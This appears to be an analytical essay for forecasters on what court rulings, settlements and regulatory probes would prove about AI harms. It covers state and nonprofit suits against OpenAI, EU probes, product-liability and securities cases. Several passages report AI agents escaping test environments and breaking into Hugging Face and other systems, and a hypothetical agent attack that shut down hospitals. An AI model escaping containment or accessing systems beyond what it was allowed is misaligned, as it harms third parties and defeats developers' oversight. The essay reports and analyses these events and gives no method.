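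Traditional examples of a public nuisance include a blocked road or a factory that fouls a town's air, and it is hard to predict how a judge will apply the idea to AI testing. OpenAI can argue that its agents broke into the servers of one company, Hugging Face, and did not disrupt the public's daily life. California alleges similar attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. It argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. The state also contends that any product that depends on a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk in future. The claim therefore depends largely on whether the judge accepts that a continuing danger interferes with the public's rights.

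The main remedy is abatement, an order to remove the nuisance. In 2014 a judge in Santa Clara County ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. An appeals court later limited the order to houses built before 1951. The judge had to find that old lead paint endangered children across ten cities and counties, and that the companies had promoted it despite knowing of the danger. Because the money was for making houses safe, nobody had to work out how many children the paint had poisoned.

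A ruling for California could be similarly broad and vague about numbers. The judge might find that OpenAI's testing endangers a considerable number of people and order the company to monitor its agents properly. If the state brought the same claim over the attack on the hospitals, the judge could find that the developer had endangered every hospital in California without deciding whether its agents killed 60 patients.

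### How California's case could end

Boone reports that OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the break-in. The company says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI does not dispute in this response that the attack took place, so the most likely remaining disputes are over what it knew, what it promised and how dangerous its testing still is.

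The case could end in several ways:

- The judge could dismiss it because neither law covers this conduct, which would leave the state's allegations untested.
- OpenAI could settle and promise stricter controls. The order might describe those controls in detail without saying what had gone wrong.
- On a motion for summary judgment, the judge could treat the break-in as undisputed, since OpenAI admits it. That would put an autonomous cyberattack by AI agents into a court ruling, though forecasters already know it happened.
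- OpenAI could win at trial because its statements were not misleading and its testing was not a nuisance. The break-in would still have happened.
- California could win on unfair competition alone. This would establish that OpenAI misled the public, acted unfairly or broke some other law, depending on the judge's reasons.
- California could also win on public nuisance, which would establish that OpenAI's conduct interfered with the rights of a considerable number of people, possibly by exposing them to danger.

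Even the last of these falls far short of critical harm, because the state's opening paragraphs describe no deaths or injuries and give no figure for the damage. A question with a threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage should not resolve yes because of this case, however large the penalty is.

A trial could still reveal a good deal. The nonprofit evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in with OpenAI's permission, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI also limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. California complains that its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively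 with the attorney general's office. A judge can order the company to hand over the rest in discovery, but an early settlement would remove that chance.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the break-in. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, humiliated professionals who trusted its answers, weakened users' critical thinking and made children addicted to it. The alleged harms include deaths, so the case is more relevant than California's to a question about people killed by AI.

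Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI has ten counts, according to Puresource News. Four allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, two negligence, and two product liability, and the others allege fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida could win several of them without proving a death. For example, the state objects that OpenAI advertises ChatGPT as reliable, and it cites a study in which about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about the news contained errors. A court could hold that this made the advertising deceptive even if no wrong answer had hurt anyone. OpenAI could then owe up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

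The negligence and product liability counts are more promising for a forecaster, because they normally require that the defendant's carelessness or product caused an injury. A verdict for Florida on one of these counts might mean that ChatGPT had contributed to a suicide or a shooting, but it might also rest on a lesser injury, so the forecaster would have to check which one the court had accepted. OpenAI may argue that these claims belong to the victims and their families, who can sue for themselves. If a judge agreed and dismissed the counts, the state could still win a large penalty on the trade practice counts, but the case would no longer include the claims most relevant to deaths.

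The wording of a question could decide whether Florida's case counts. Suicides in different towns over several years are not a single incident, so a question modelled on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude them, even if there were hundreds. A question about total deaths by a deadline could include them. A mass shooting is a single incident, but few kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the court would have to separate the chatbot's contribution from the gunman's.

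A ruling may come well before a verdict. On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Courts decide such requests on limited evidence, partly by asking whether the plaintiff is likely to win. If the court granted the injunction, newspapers could truthfully report that a judge had halted work on OpenAI's models over safety fears, but the judge would not have made a final finding that ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

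On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states' examples of harm include violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. The states also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count could lead an Iowa judge to rule on some of the same events as the judge in San Francisco.

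With Florida's, these suits put similar claims before nine state courts. A question that requires only one court to find against OpenAI has nine chances to resolve yes, but those chances are probably linked. The eight newer suits share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages, so a weakness in one is probably a weakness in all of them. If each state had a 10% chance of winning a finding before the deadline, the chance of at least one finding would be somewhere between 10%, if all nine cases succeeded or failed together, and about 61%, if they were independent.

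The states could also settle with OpenAI together. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims resemble those that states brought against Meta, which reached a settlement in August. A similar deal with OpenAI could change how ChatGPT treats children across much of the country without determining whether it had contributed to any particular death. If OpenAI won at trial in one state, it could still lose in others, because their courts apply their own states' laws and could hear different examples of harm.

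### Two suits by nonprofits

Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, although they cannot collect civil penalties. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST bases its unfair competition claim on an alleged violation of the state's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing one to be accessed, without permission. The group wants a court order against further break-ins and seeks no damages.

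This case comes closer than the others to asking a court to hold that AI agents carried out an illegal cyberattack. LASST also relies on a California law, in force since 1 January 2026, that stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and it has at least two ways to win without disputing the attack.

The defendant could argue that LASST has no right to sue. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In 2023, California's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to rely on diverted staff time, so LASST's argument is plausible. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential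 plaintiff", was doing nothing. A court can examine an attack in detail only if someone sues, and the direct victim may prefer not to.

OpenAI could also argue that it did not act knowingly, since it says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The ban on blaming an autonomous AI removes one defence, but LASST must still prove each element required by the computer crime law. If the judge found that OpenAI had been careless but had not known what its agents were doing, LASST would lose. Forecasters would be wrong to treat that loss as evidence that no AI-run cyberattack had occurred.

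If LASST won, the court would probably have held OpenAI legally responsible for unauthorised access by its agents. That would be enough to answer a question about whether AI agents had broken into a company, but the judge would not need to measure the damage.

On 12 November a group of nonprofits that includes Public Citizen, represented by some of the same lawyers, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They want the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes recent incidents, including an AI agent that gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are worrying but small, and the plaintiffs' main argument is about what could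 happen next.

For this they rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a document Anthropic filed in November for its planned share offering, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. A judge could accept these warnings, conclude that the companies' conduct is unfair and grant an injunction without finding that any catastrophe had happened.

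The suit faces serious obstacles, and the judge might dismiss it because the plaintiffs have lost no money or property, or because decisions about a whole industry belong to legislatures. In either case, the judge would not have decided how dangerous the models are. The judge might also order narrower safeguards, such as better isolation of test agents. That would suggest that the plaintiffs had proved something about current practices, but not that development had to stop.

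If the court ordered a halt, forecasters should lower their estimate of the probability of an AI disaster in the following years, as long as they expect the companies to obey and developers elsewhere not to take over the halted work. A question that treated any major court loss for AI developers as a sign of catastrophe would wrongly count such an order as one, even though it would make catastrophe less likely.

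### The European Commission's planned investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic may soon face formal investigations in Europe as well. The European Commission plans to open them as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

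Opening an investigation would show only that the Commission suspects a breach of the AI Act. The Commission might then close the case without a decision. It might accept promises from the companies and make them binding. Forecasters would then learn what the companies had agreed to change, but perhaps not whether they had broken the law. Or the Commission might find a breach and impose a fine, which requires no proof of harm.

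The companies may also have a defence with no close parallel in the American cases. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act. If the Commission or the EU's Court of Justice accepted that argument, the proceedings could end without a fine even if an agent had escaped from a test and done a great deal of damage before its developer released the model.

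## What product-liability verdicts prove

Product-liability suits, in which people seek compensation for harm caused by a company's product, are the most likely source of a finding that an AI system hurt somebody, because a person who sues over an injury has to prove it. California can win its case against OpenAI without showing that anyone was hurt. Juries have already decided some closely related product-liability cases, involving a car with a driver-assistance system and social media apps that use algorithms to choose what people see.

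### Defect, causation and damage

The plaintiff must first prove that the product was defective, under strict liability, or that the company was careless, under negligence. A defect can be a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Every copy of a program is the same, so plaintiffs suing over software usually challenge the design or the warnings. Courts commonly ask whether a design is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether its risks outweigh its benefits when the company could have chosen a safer design.

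Whether software counts as a product is still in dispute. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead over the app's design, but not over the ideas in its replies. The case later settled.

A design can be defective even if the system does exactly what its designers intended. A verdict against a developer therefore does not necessarily mean that an AI system malfunctioned, let alone that it escaped anyone's control.

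Causation is easier to establish in law than a newspaper reader might expect. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, a cause "need not be the only explanation" for an injury. In many states, the product need only have been a substantial factor. The families in the hospital case could therefore win even if the hospitals' neglected defences had also contributed to the deaths.

Finally, the plaintiff must prove damage, and jurors decide how much money to award for it. They may add punitive damages to punish the company, so the total can be many times the amount awarded for the injury itself.

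### Can it happen, and did it happen here?

Lawyers distinguish between general causation, which is whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm, and specific causation, which is whether it caused that harm to the plaintiff. In the hospital case, few people would doubt that shutting down a hospital's computers for days can kill patients. It would be much harder to show that one man with advanced heart failure would have lived if his ambulance had not turned back.

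Every plaintiff can fail to prove specific causation even when the total number of deaths caused is hardly in doubt. Suppose 150 patients died in those hospitals during the shutdown, and 90 would have died in an ordinary period of the same length. The attack killed about 60 people. But if nothing else distinguishes the patients, the chance that it killed any particular one is 60 in 150, or 40%. Each family falls short of the "more likely than not" standard, so the developer could win all 150 cases.

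If only 50 patients would ordinarily have died, the attack killed about 100, and the chance that it caused any given patient's death rises to 67%. Every family could now win, including the 50 whose relatives would have died anyway. Some American courts reason this way, looking for statistics showing that a product at least doubled the risk, because beyond that point it accounts for more than half of the cases. Medical records would separate strong claims from weak ones, so real results would be less extreme. Still, the number of successful claims can be far above or below the number of deaths the attack caused.

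Jurors usually need experts to answer these questions, and the judge decides which experts they hear. In federal court, the side calling an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method. This screening goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. If the judge excludes a plaintiff's only expert on causation, the plaintiff will normally lose without a trial.

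Judges can disagree about similar science. In December 2022 a federal judge in Florida excluded the experts who linked the heartburn drug Zantac to cancer, which ended thousands of claims. A Delaware judge admitted experts on the same question in 2024, and the state's Supreme Court reversed her decision in 2025. The first plaintiffs after an AI disaster could have weak cases, because researchers may not have had time to study what happened. If a developer wins in 2028 because that research is missing, later studies could still show that its system killed people.

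### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

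Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, and their claims of defective design and failure to warn reached a federal jury in Miami. In August 2025 the jurors put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled. The award of about $243 million included $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The rest was compensation, Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in losses, with $23.1 million going to Angulo and $19.5 million to the Benavides estate.

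Dividing the blame like this is known as comparative fault. The 33% is Tesla's share of the blame, not the probability that Autopilot contributed to the crash. The jurors had to accept that Autopilot contributed before they could assign Tesla a share, though they considered a human twice as responsible. A forecasting question about whether an AI system was "a cause" of a death would resolve yes on such a verdict, assuming that Autopilot counts as AI. If the question required "a primary cause", as Manifold's does, people would disagree about whether 33% was enough.

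Press reports also don't make clear what the jurors thought Autopilot had done wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that they held Tesla responsible because its technology failed, while Autoblog reported that they blamed Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot for helping drivers become inattentive. A forecaster who cares about malfunctions would want to know whether the jurors blamed the system for missing an obstacle or for encouraging the driver to look away. Tesla maintains that the technology had nothing to do with the crash.

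Tesla asked for a new trial. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. A judge deciding such a request mainly considers whether reasonable jurors could have reached their verdict, so her ruling adds only a little to the evidence that they were right. The company was expected to appeal.

The case might easily have ended without a finding. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million and Tesla refused.

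### K.G.M. v. Meta and Google

K.G.M. is a woman of about 20 who began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She argued that features such as infinite scrolling and AI-based selection of content led to compulsive use, eating disorders, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to Grossman and Ramberg's *Addictive software litigation*, an analysis for insurers by the financial data company Moody's. TikTok and Snap settled with her before trial. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against the remaining defendants, Meta and Google.

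The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google. They also found that both companies had acted with malice and added $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against Google, bringing the total award to $6 million, the Daily Journal reports.

With a general verdict, jurors announce only who wins and how much. With a special verdict, they answer separate questions of fact, and a reader can see which parts of the plaintiff's case they accepted. This jury used a form of the second kind. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta has seven questions, which in shortened form are:

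1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did Meta fail to warn of the danger adequately?
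6. Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions, so they faulted both the design and the missing warning. The separate answers could also matter on appeal, where judges might reject one theory and leave the other in place.

Even so, the answers leave out much of what a forecaster would want to know. The second question doesn't specify whether "harm" meant depression, an eating disorder or something else. The first covers Instagram's design and operation as a whole, so the jurors did not have to decide which feature, such as the recommendation algorithm or infinite scrolling, was to blame. K.G.M.'s lawyers had criticised AI-based content selection, but the verdict doesn't establish that AI hurt her. Only the third question is about minors in general,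 and it concerns danger, not how many were harmed.

Causation was the main dispute. Lawyers writing for Thomson Reuters (2026) describe it as a choice between the platforms' design and factors in K.G.M.'s own life and background, and note that negligence law does not require a sole cause. Meta says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Instagram could have been a substantial factor even if her background mattered more. Two of the twelve jurors disagreed with the majority on negligence and harm.

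In June the trial judge rejected Meta's and Google's requests to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies had said they would appeal, so a question that requires a final judgment could not be resolved yet.

### New Mexico v. Meta

The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. The state's attorney general sued under consumer protection and public nuisance law rather than product-liability law, but the case went further than either of the others towards deciding how many people a product had harmed.

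The jurors found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the instruction they followed. They had to estimate how many people under 18 used the platform because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. That estimate could include a teenager who used Instagram every day and came to no harm, so it is not a count of injured children.

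The jurors probably settled on 37,500 teenagers and counted each twice, so the figure of 75,000 may not mean 75,000 people either. Grossman and Ramberg give the number of violations as 37,500, and MLex reports that the jury's decision on a second claim doubled the fine. The state's request fits this explanation, because SGI Europe reports that it sought more than $2 billion on the basis of 207,800 teenage users, which works out at two $5,000 penalties for each.

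Another New Mexico case against Meta, about the privacy of user data, shows that such counts can far exceed the number of people affected. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that jurors found 26 statements misleading and multiplied them by their potential audience, reaching more than 43 million violations in a state of 2.1 million people. The judge calculated that the law would justify a penalty of more than $219 billion, but imposed $25 billion in October. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion and is expected to appeal.

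The child-safety case had a second phase in May, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury. The state claimed that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. Its health science expert, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. The judge found their approach too restrictive. He accepted Ward's analysis and concluded that Meta's platforms were "a cause of and substantial contributing factor to" a youth mental health crisis that affected tens of thousands of children. In August he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment.

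This ruling is far more useful for forecasting mass harm than the verdict for K.G.M., because the judge considered a whole population, chose between competing experts and explained his choice in writing. In principle, a nuisance claim against an AI developer could lead to similar findings.

Ward's figures have limits that would matter for a forecast. They cover all social media, and the judge accepted that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's apps. He did not work out how many of the affected children would have been well without Instagram and Facebook, and he did not attribute any number of deaths to Meta. He cited evidence that 27.8% of child suicides in the state between 2020 and 2022 involved concerns related to social media or technology, but this does not show that those concerns caused the suicides.

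The arithmetic of the hospital example also applies to Ward's estimates. He calculated that 26% of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. A teenager picked at random from that group therefore has a 26% chance of being someone whose symptoms social media caused. On that figure alone, each member of the group would lose an individual suit, even though the state won a ruling that covered them all.

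The judgment also covers Meta's AI chatbots. The judge wrote that it was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that adolescents and others would use them in harmful ways, and he ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations with users under 18 in New Mexico. His decision was about the risk of harm, and he did not identify a child whom a chatbot had injured.

Meta intends to appeal this ruling too, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *Meta to appeal $567M ruling in New Mexico child mental health case* reports.

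### Suits over deaths linked to chatbots

Several families have sued over deaths that they blame directly on an AI system. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months. Raine v. OpenAI includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The parents allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family.

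OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that Adam had thought about suicide long before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The same month, plaintiffs in California filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions about her.

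If a jury in the Raine case answered the same questions as the K.G.M. jury, a yes to the second question would mean that OpenAI's negligence was a substantial factor in harming Adam. That would come close to a finding that an AI system had helped cause a death. The jury could also find that OpenAI was negligent but that its negligence didn't cause the harm, if jurors thought ChatGPT was badly designed but Adam would have died anyway.

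Unlike K.G.M., these plaintiffs have chat logs that record what the product told the user and when. The logs can't show what the user would have done without it. Using ChatGPT before a suicide doesn't establish causation either, because some suicidal users would have died whatever the chatbot wrote. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

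The Meta rulings may help such cases reach a jury. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post, but Judge Biedscheid held that it does not cover claims about a platform's own design. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that the same reasoning threatens OpenAI in Nippon Life v. OpenAI, a dispute over legal advice from ChatGPT. A chatbot also writes its own replies, which makes it harder for its developer to argue that someone else wrote them.

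### From one plaintiff to fifty

Even if the Raines and every other family won, a question about critical harm with a threshold of 50 victims would still be open, because each jury would have decided only one family's case.

The process courts use to handle large numbers of similar suits isn't designed to count victims. Courts assign the cases to one judge, who oversees shared discovery and rules on common issues. The judge and the lawyers then select a few cases, called bellwethers, to try first. Both sides learn how jurors react to the evidence and what a claim might be worth, and they use this to negotiate over the rest. K.G.M.'s trial was the first bellwether from a group in Los Angeles that had 1,168 cases pending in March 2026. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Oakland oversees thousands more from around the country.

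A bellwether verdict normally decides only the case the jury heard. Judges can sometimes prevent a company from relitigating an issue it has already lost, such as whether a product was defective, but other plaintiffs must still prove their own injuries. When the next two plaintiffs in Los Angeles asked for a joint trial, a lawyer for Meta objected that theirs were "fundamentally different cases" (Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*).

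The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection. Meta settled on 30 October, and Snap settled on 2 November with two teenagers who blamed its app for depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026). The Los Angeles group of cases had therefore produced one verdict, about one woman. Her trial lasted almost eight weeks, and at that pace a single courtroom would need nearly eight years to reach 51 verdicts.

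Forecasters cannot extrapolate from verdicts to the remaining cases. Lawyers choose bellwether cases, the ones tried first, partly because they are typical and partly for tactical reasons, and companies can settle the cases they most expect to lose. The number of pending suits is not a reliable count of victims either, since nobody has tested most of the claims.

### The General Motors ignition switch

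General Motors' faulty ignition switch shows how much a death toll can depend on who does the counting. In February 2014 the company began recalling small cars, such as the Chevrolet Cobalt, whose switch could slip out of position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and could keep the airbags from inflating. GM first linked the defect to six deaths, then raised the number to 13 within two weeks. It counted front-seat occupants who died in head-on crashes in which the airbags did not inflate.

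GM then paid for a compensation fund and let the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, who administered it, decide who qualified. He received 4,343 claims and, by the time he finished in 2015, had accepted 124 for deaths and 275 for injuries. The fund paid about $595 million.

The two death counts differ almost tenfold, partly because they measured different things. Feinberg could include deaths outside the front seats, and he had police reports, medical records and other evidence from families whom GM had not known about. He accepted circumstantial evidence that the switch was a substantial cause of a crash, and ignored whether the driver had been drunk or speeding. Families had a financial reason to apply, and in some accepted cases the switch may have made no difference. But he rejected about nine claims in ten, and some victims' relatives probably never applied. The true number is uncertain, but it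 is probably much closer to 124 than to 13.

A question with a threshold of 50 deaths would have resolved no on GM's figure and yes on Feinberg's. If the question had required a court to find that number, it would have resolved no even after the fund finished, because Feinberg was not a judge and no jury had to count the deaths.

The bellwether trials would not have helped. In March 2016, jurors in New York considered a crash on an icy bridge in New Orleans. In separate answers, they found that GM's ignition switch made the car unreasonably dangerous and that GM had failed to warn drivers, but that the switch had not caused this crash. The plaintiffs therefore lost on specific causation. A forecaster who saw only that GM had won might have concluded that the switch was harmless.

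### Presumed facts under European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue over software, partly by allowing courts to presume facts that a plaintiff cannot prove. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and the directive treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

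Liability is strict, so injured people do not have to show carelessness. They must still prove a defect, damage and the link between the two. But if they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it knows. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
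- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. Where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the injured person shows that they are likely. Lawmakers wrote this rule with AI in mind, because few patients could explain how a neural network reached its output. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

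In a European version of the hospital case, the families could ask for the logs of the developer's agents. If the developer refused, the court would presume that its system was defective. The developer would owe the families just as much even though a criminal directed the attack, because the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product when a third party contributed to the damage. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospitals could not use it to recover their own losses. A court applying it would therefore have no reason to decide whether the attack had cost a billion dollars.

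The strength of a presumed defect as evidence depends on why the court presumed it. A company that withholds its logs may be hiding something damning, or it may prefer paying one family to revealing trade secrets. A broken safety rule shows that the developer fell short of a legal standard, but not what its agents did during the incident. An obvious malfunction is much stronger evidence, because the claimant had to prove both the malfunction and the damage it caused before the court could presume a defect.

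The rule for complex cases is harder to judge. It lets a court presume a causal link that is likely, and a civil jury in the United States also decides what is more likely than not. A link that a German court presumes under this rule may therefore be about as well supported as one that an American jury has found, even though German courts ordinarily apply a much higher standard and expect a judge to be convinced that a fact is true.

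How much a judgment proves also depends on how hard the developer contested the case. If the developer handed over its logs, called its own experts and still failed to rebut the presumption, the court has heard both sides and the result deserves nearly as much weight as a proven fact. The judgment is weak evidence of what the developer's agents did if the developer left the presumption unchallenged because the claim was small.

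## What securities lawsuits prove

When a company's shares fall after a disaster, its investors can sue as well. They have to prove that the company misled them and that they lost money as a result. Unlike plaintiffs in a product-liability case, they can win without proving that anyone was injured.

### Why investors sue so soon

Suppose the developer whose agents shut down the hospitals is publicly traded, and its shares fall by a fifth in the week after the attack. Investors can see their losses at once in the share price, while the families' lawyers need medical records and experts before they can say why a patient died. The same few public statements may have misled thousands of shareholders, so one shareholder can sue on behalf of all of them in a class action. Law firms also compete for the lead role. After the first suit is filed, other investors have about two months to apply to lead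 the case, and the judge usually picks the applicant who lost the most.

A complaint can therefore appear before lawyers have investigated much. In October 2023, a self-driving taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. About two months later, the Rosen Law Firm's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2023), a draft suit against GM, still had a blank for the plaintiff's name. The firm pleaded almost everything on "information and belief", as Florida did against OpenAI.

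### The elements of a Rule 10b-5 claim

Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets. The rule forbids misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *College Retirement Equities Fund, et al. v. The Boeing Company, et al* (2026) sets out what investors must show:

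- the company made a false or misleading statement;
- the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it important;
- whoever made it knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, a state of mind that lawyers call scienter;
- investors relied on it when they bought or sold;
- they lost money;
- the statement caused that loss.

Reliance is usually the easiest element to establish. In a large public market, courts presume that the share price reflects what the company has said, so investors don't have to show that they read its statements. The presumption doesn't help private investors, so a developer without traded shares is much less likely to face a class action of this kind, whatever its models have done. Anthropic, for example, was still planning its share offering in November 2026.

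The last element, loss causation, comes from the Supreme Court's decision in Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo (2005). Investors accused a drug company of misleading them about an asthma device, and argued that they lost money as soon as they overpaid for the shares. The Court disagreed, because the investors could have sold at the same inflated price the next day. Investors must connect their loss to the misstatement, typically by showing that the price fell when the truth came out.

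In the hospital case, suppose the developer had told investors that its agents could not reach outside networks without a human's approval. The shares fall 15% on news of the attack. They fall another 5% a month later, when a newspaper publishes a memo showing that executives knew the approval step did not work. Investors could most easily tie the 5% fall to the false statement. They could also try to recover the 15% by arguing that the attack had already exposed the falsehood, but the developer would answer that the first fall reflected lost customers and expected lawsuits.

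The trial would be about a memo, a sentence in a press release and two days of share prices. Nobody would need to dispute the 60 deaths, and the legal issues would be the same if there had been six deaths or none.

### Pleading fraud without the company's documents

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 makes these cases unusually hard to start. Most plaintiffs need only a plausible claim, but investors must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and give specific facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter. That inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

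The same law halts discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending, with narrow exceptions. Investors therefore have to describe what executives knew before they can demand internal documents, so they depend on former employees, leaks and official inquiries. Much of the information about a disaster in an early securities complaint thus comes from sources a forecaster can consult directly.

A dismissal may also mean only that the investors lacked a source inside the company.

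### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automated system called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when the plane seemed close to stalling. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and in October 2018 a faulty reading led it to force down a Lion Air plane, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines plane, killing all 157 people on board.

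Investors sued in Chicago about a month after the second crash, alleging that Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had misled them about the plane's safety. The judge let some claims proceed in 2024 and certified a class on 16 March 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit*, 2026). The investors claim more than $15 billion, according to Willkie (2026), a law firm that filed a brief supporting Boeing. In May 2026 an appeals court agreed to review whether they could sue as a class (Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit*, 2026). The case had not reached trial more than seven years after the crashes.

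The College Retirement case, a separate suit by a group of equity funds, shows what such a trial would be about. The funds accused Boeing and its executives of making 341 misleading statements. On 31 March 2026 Judge Manish Shah let claims over 25 of those statements go forward, some only in part.

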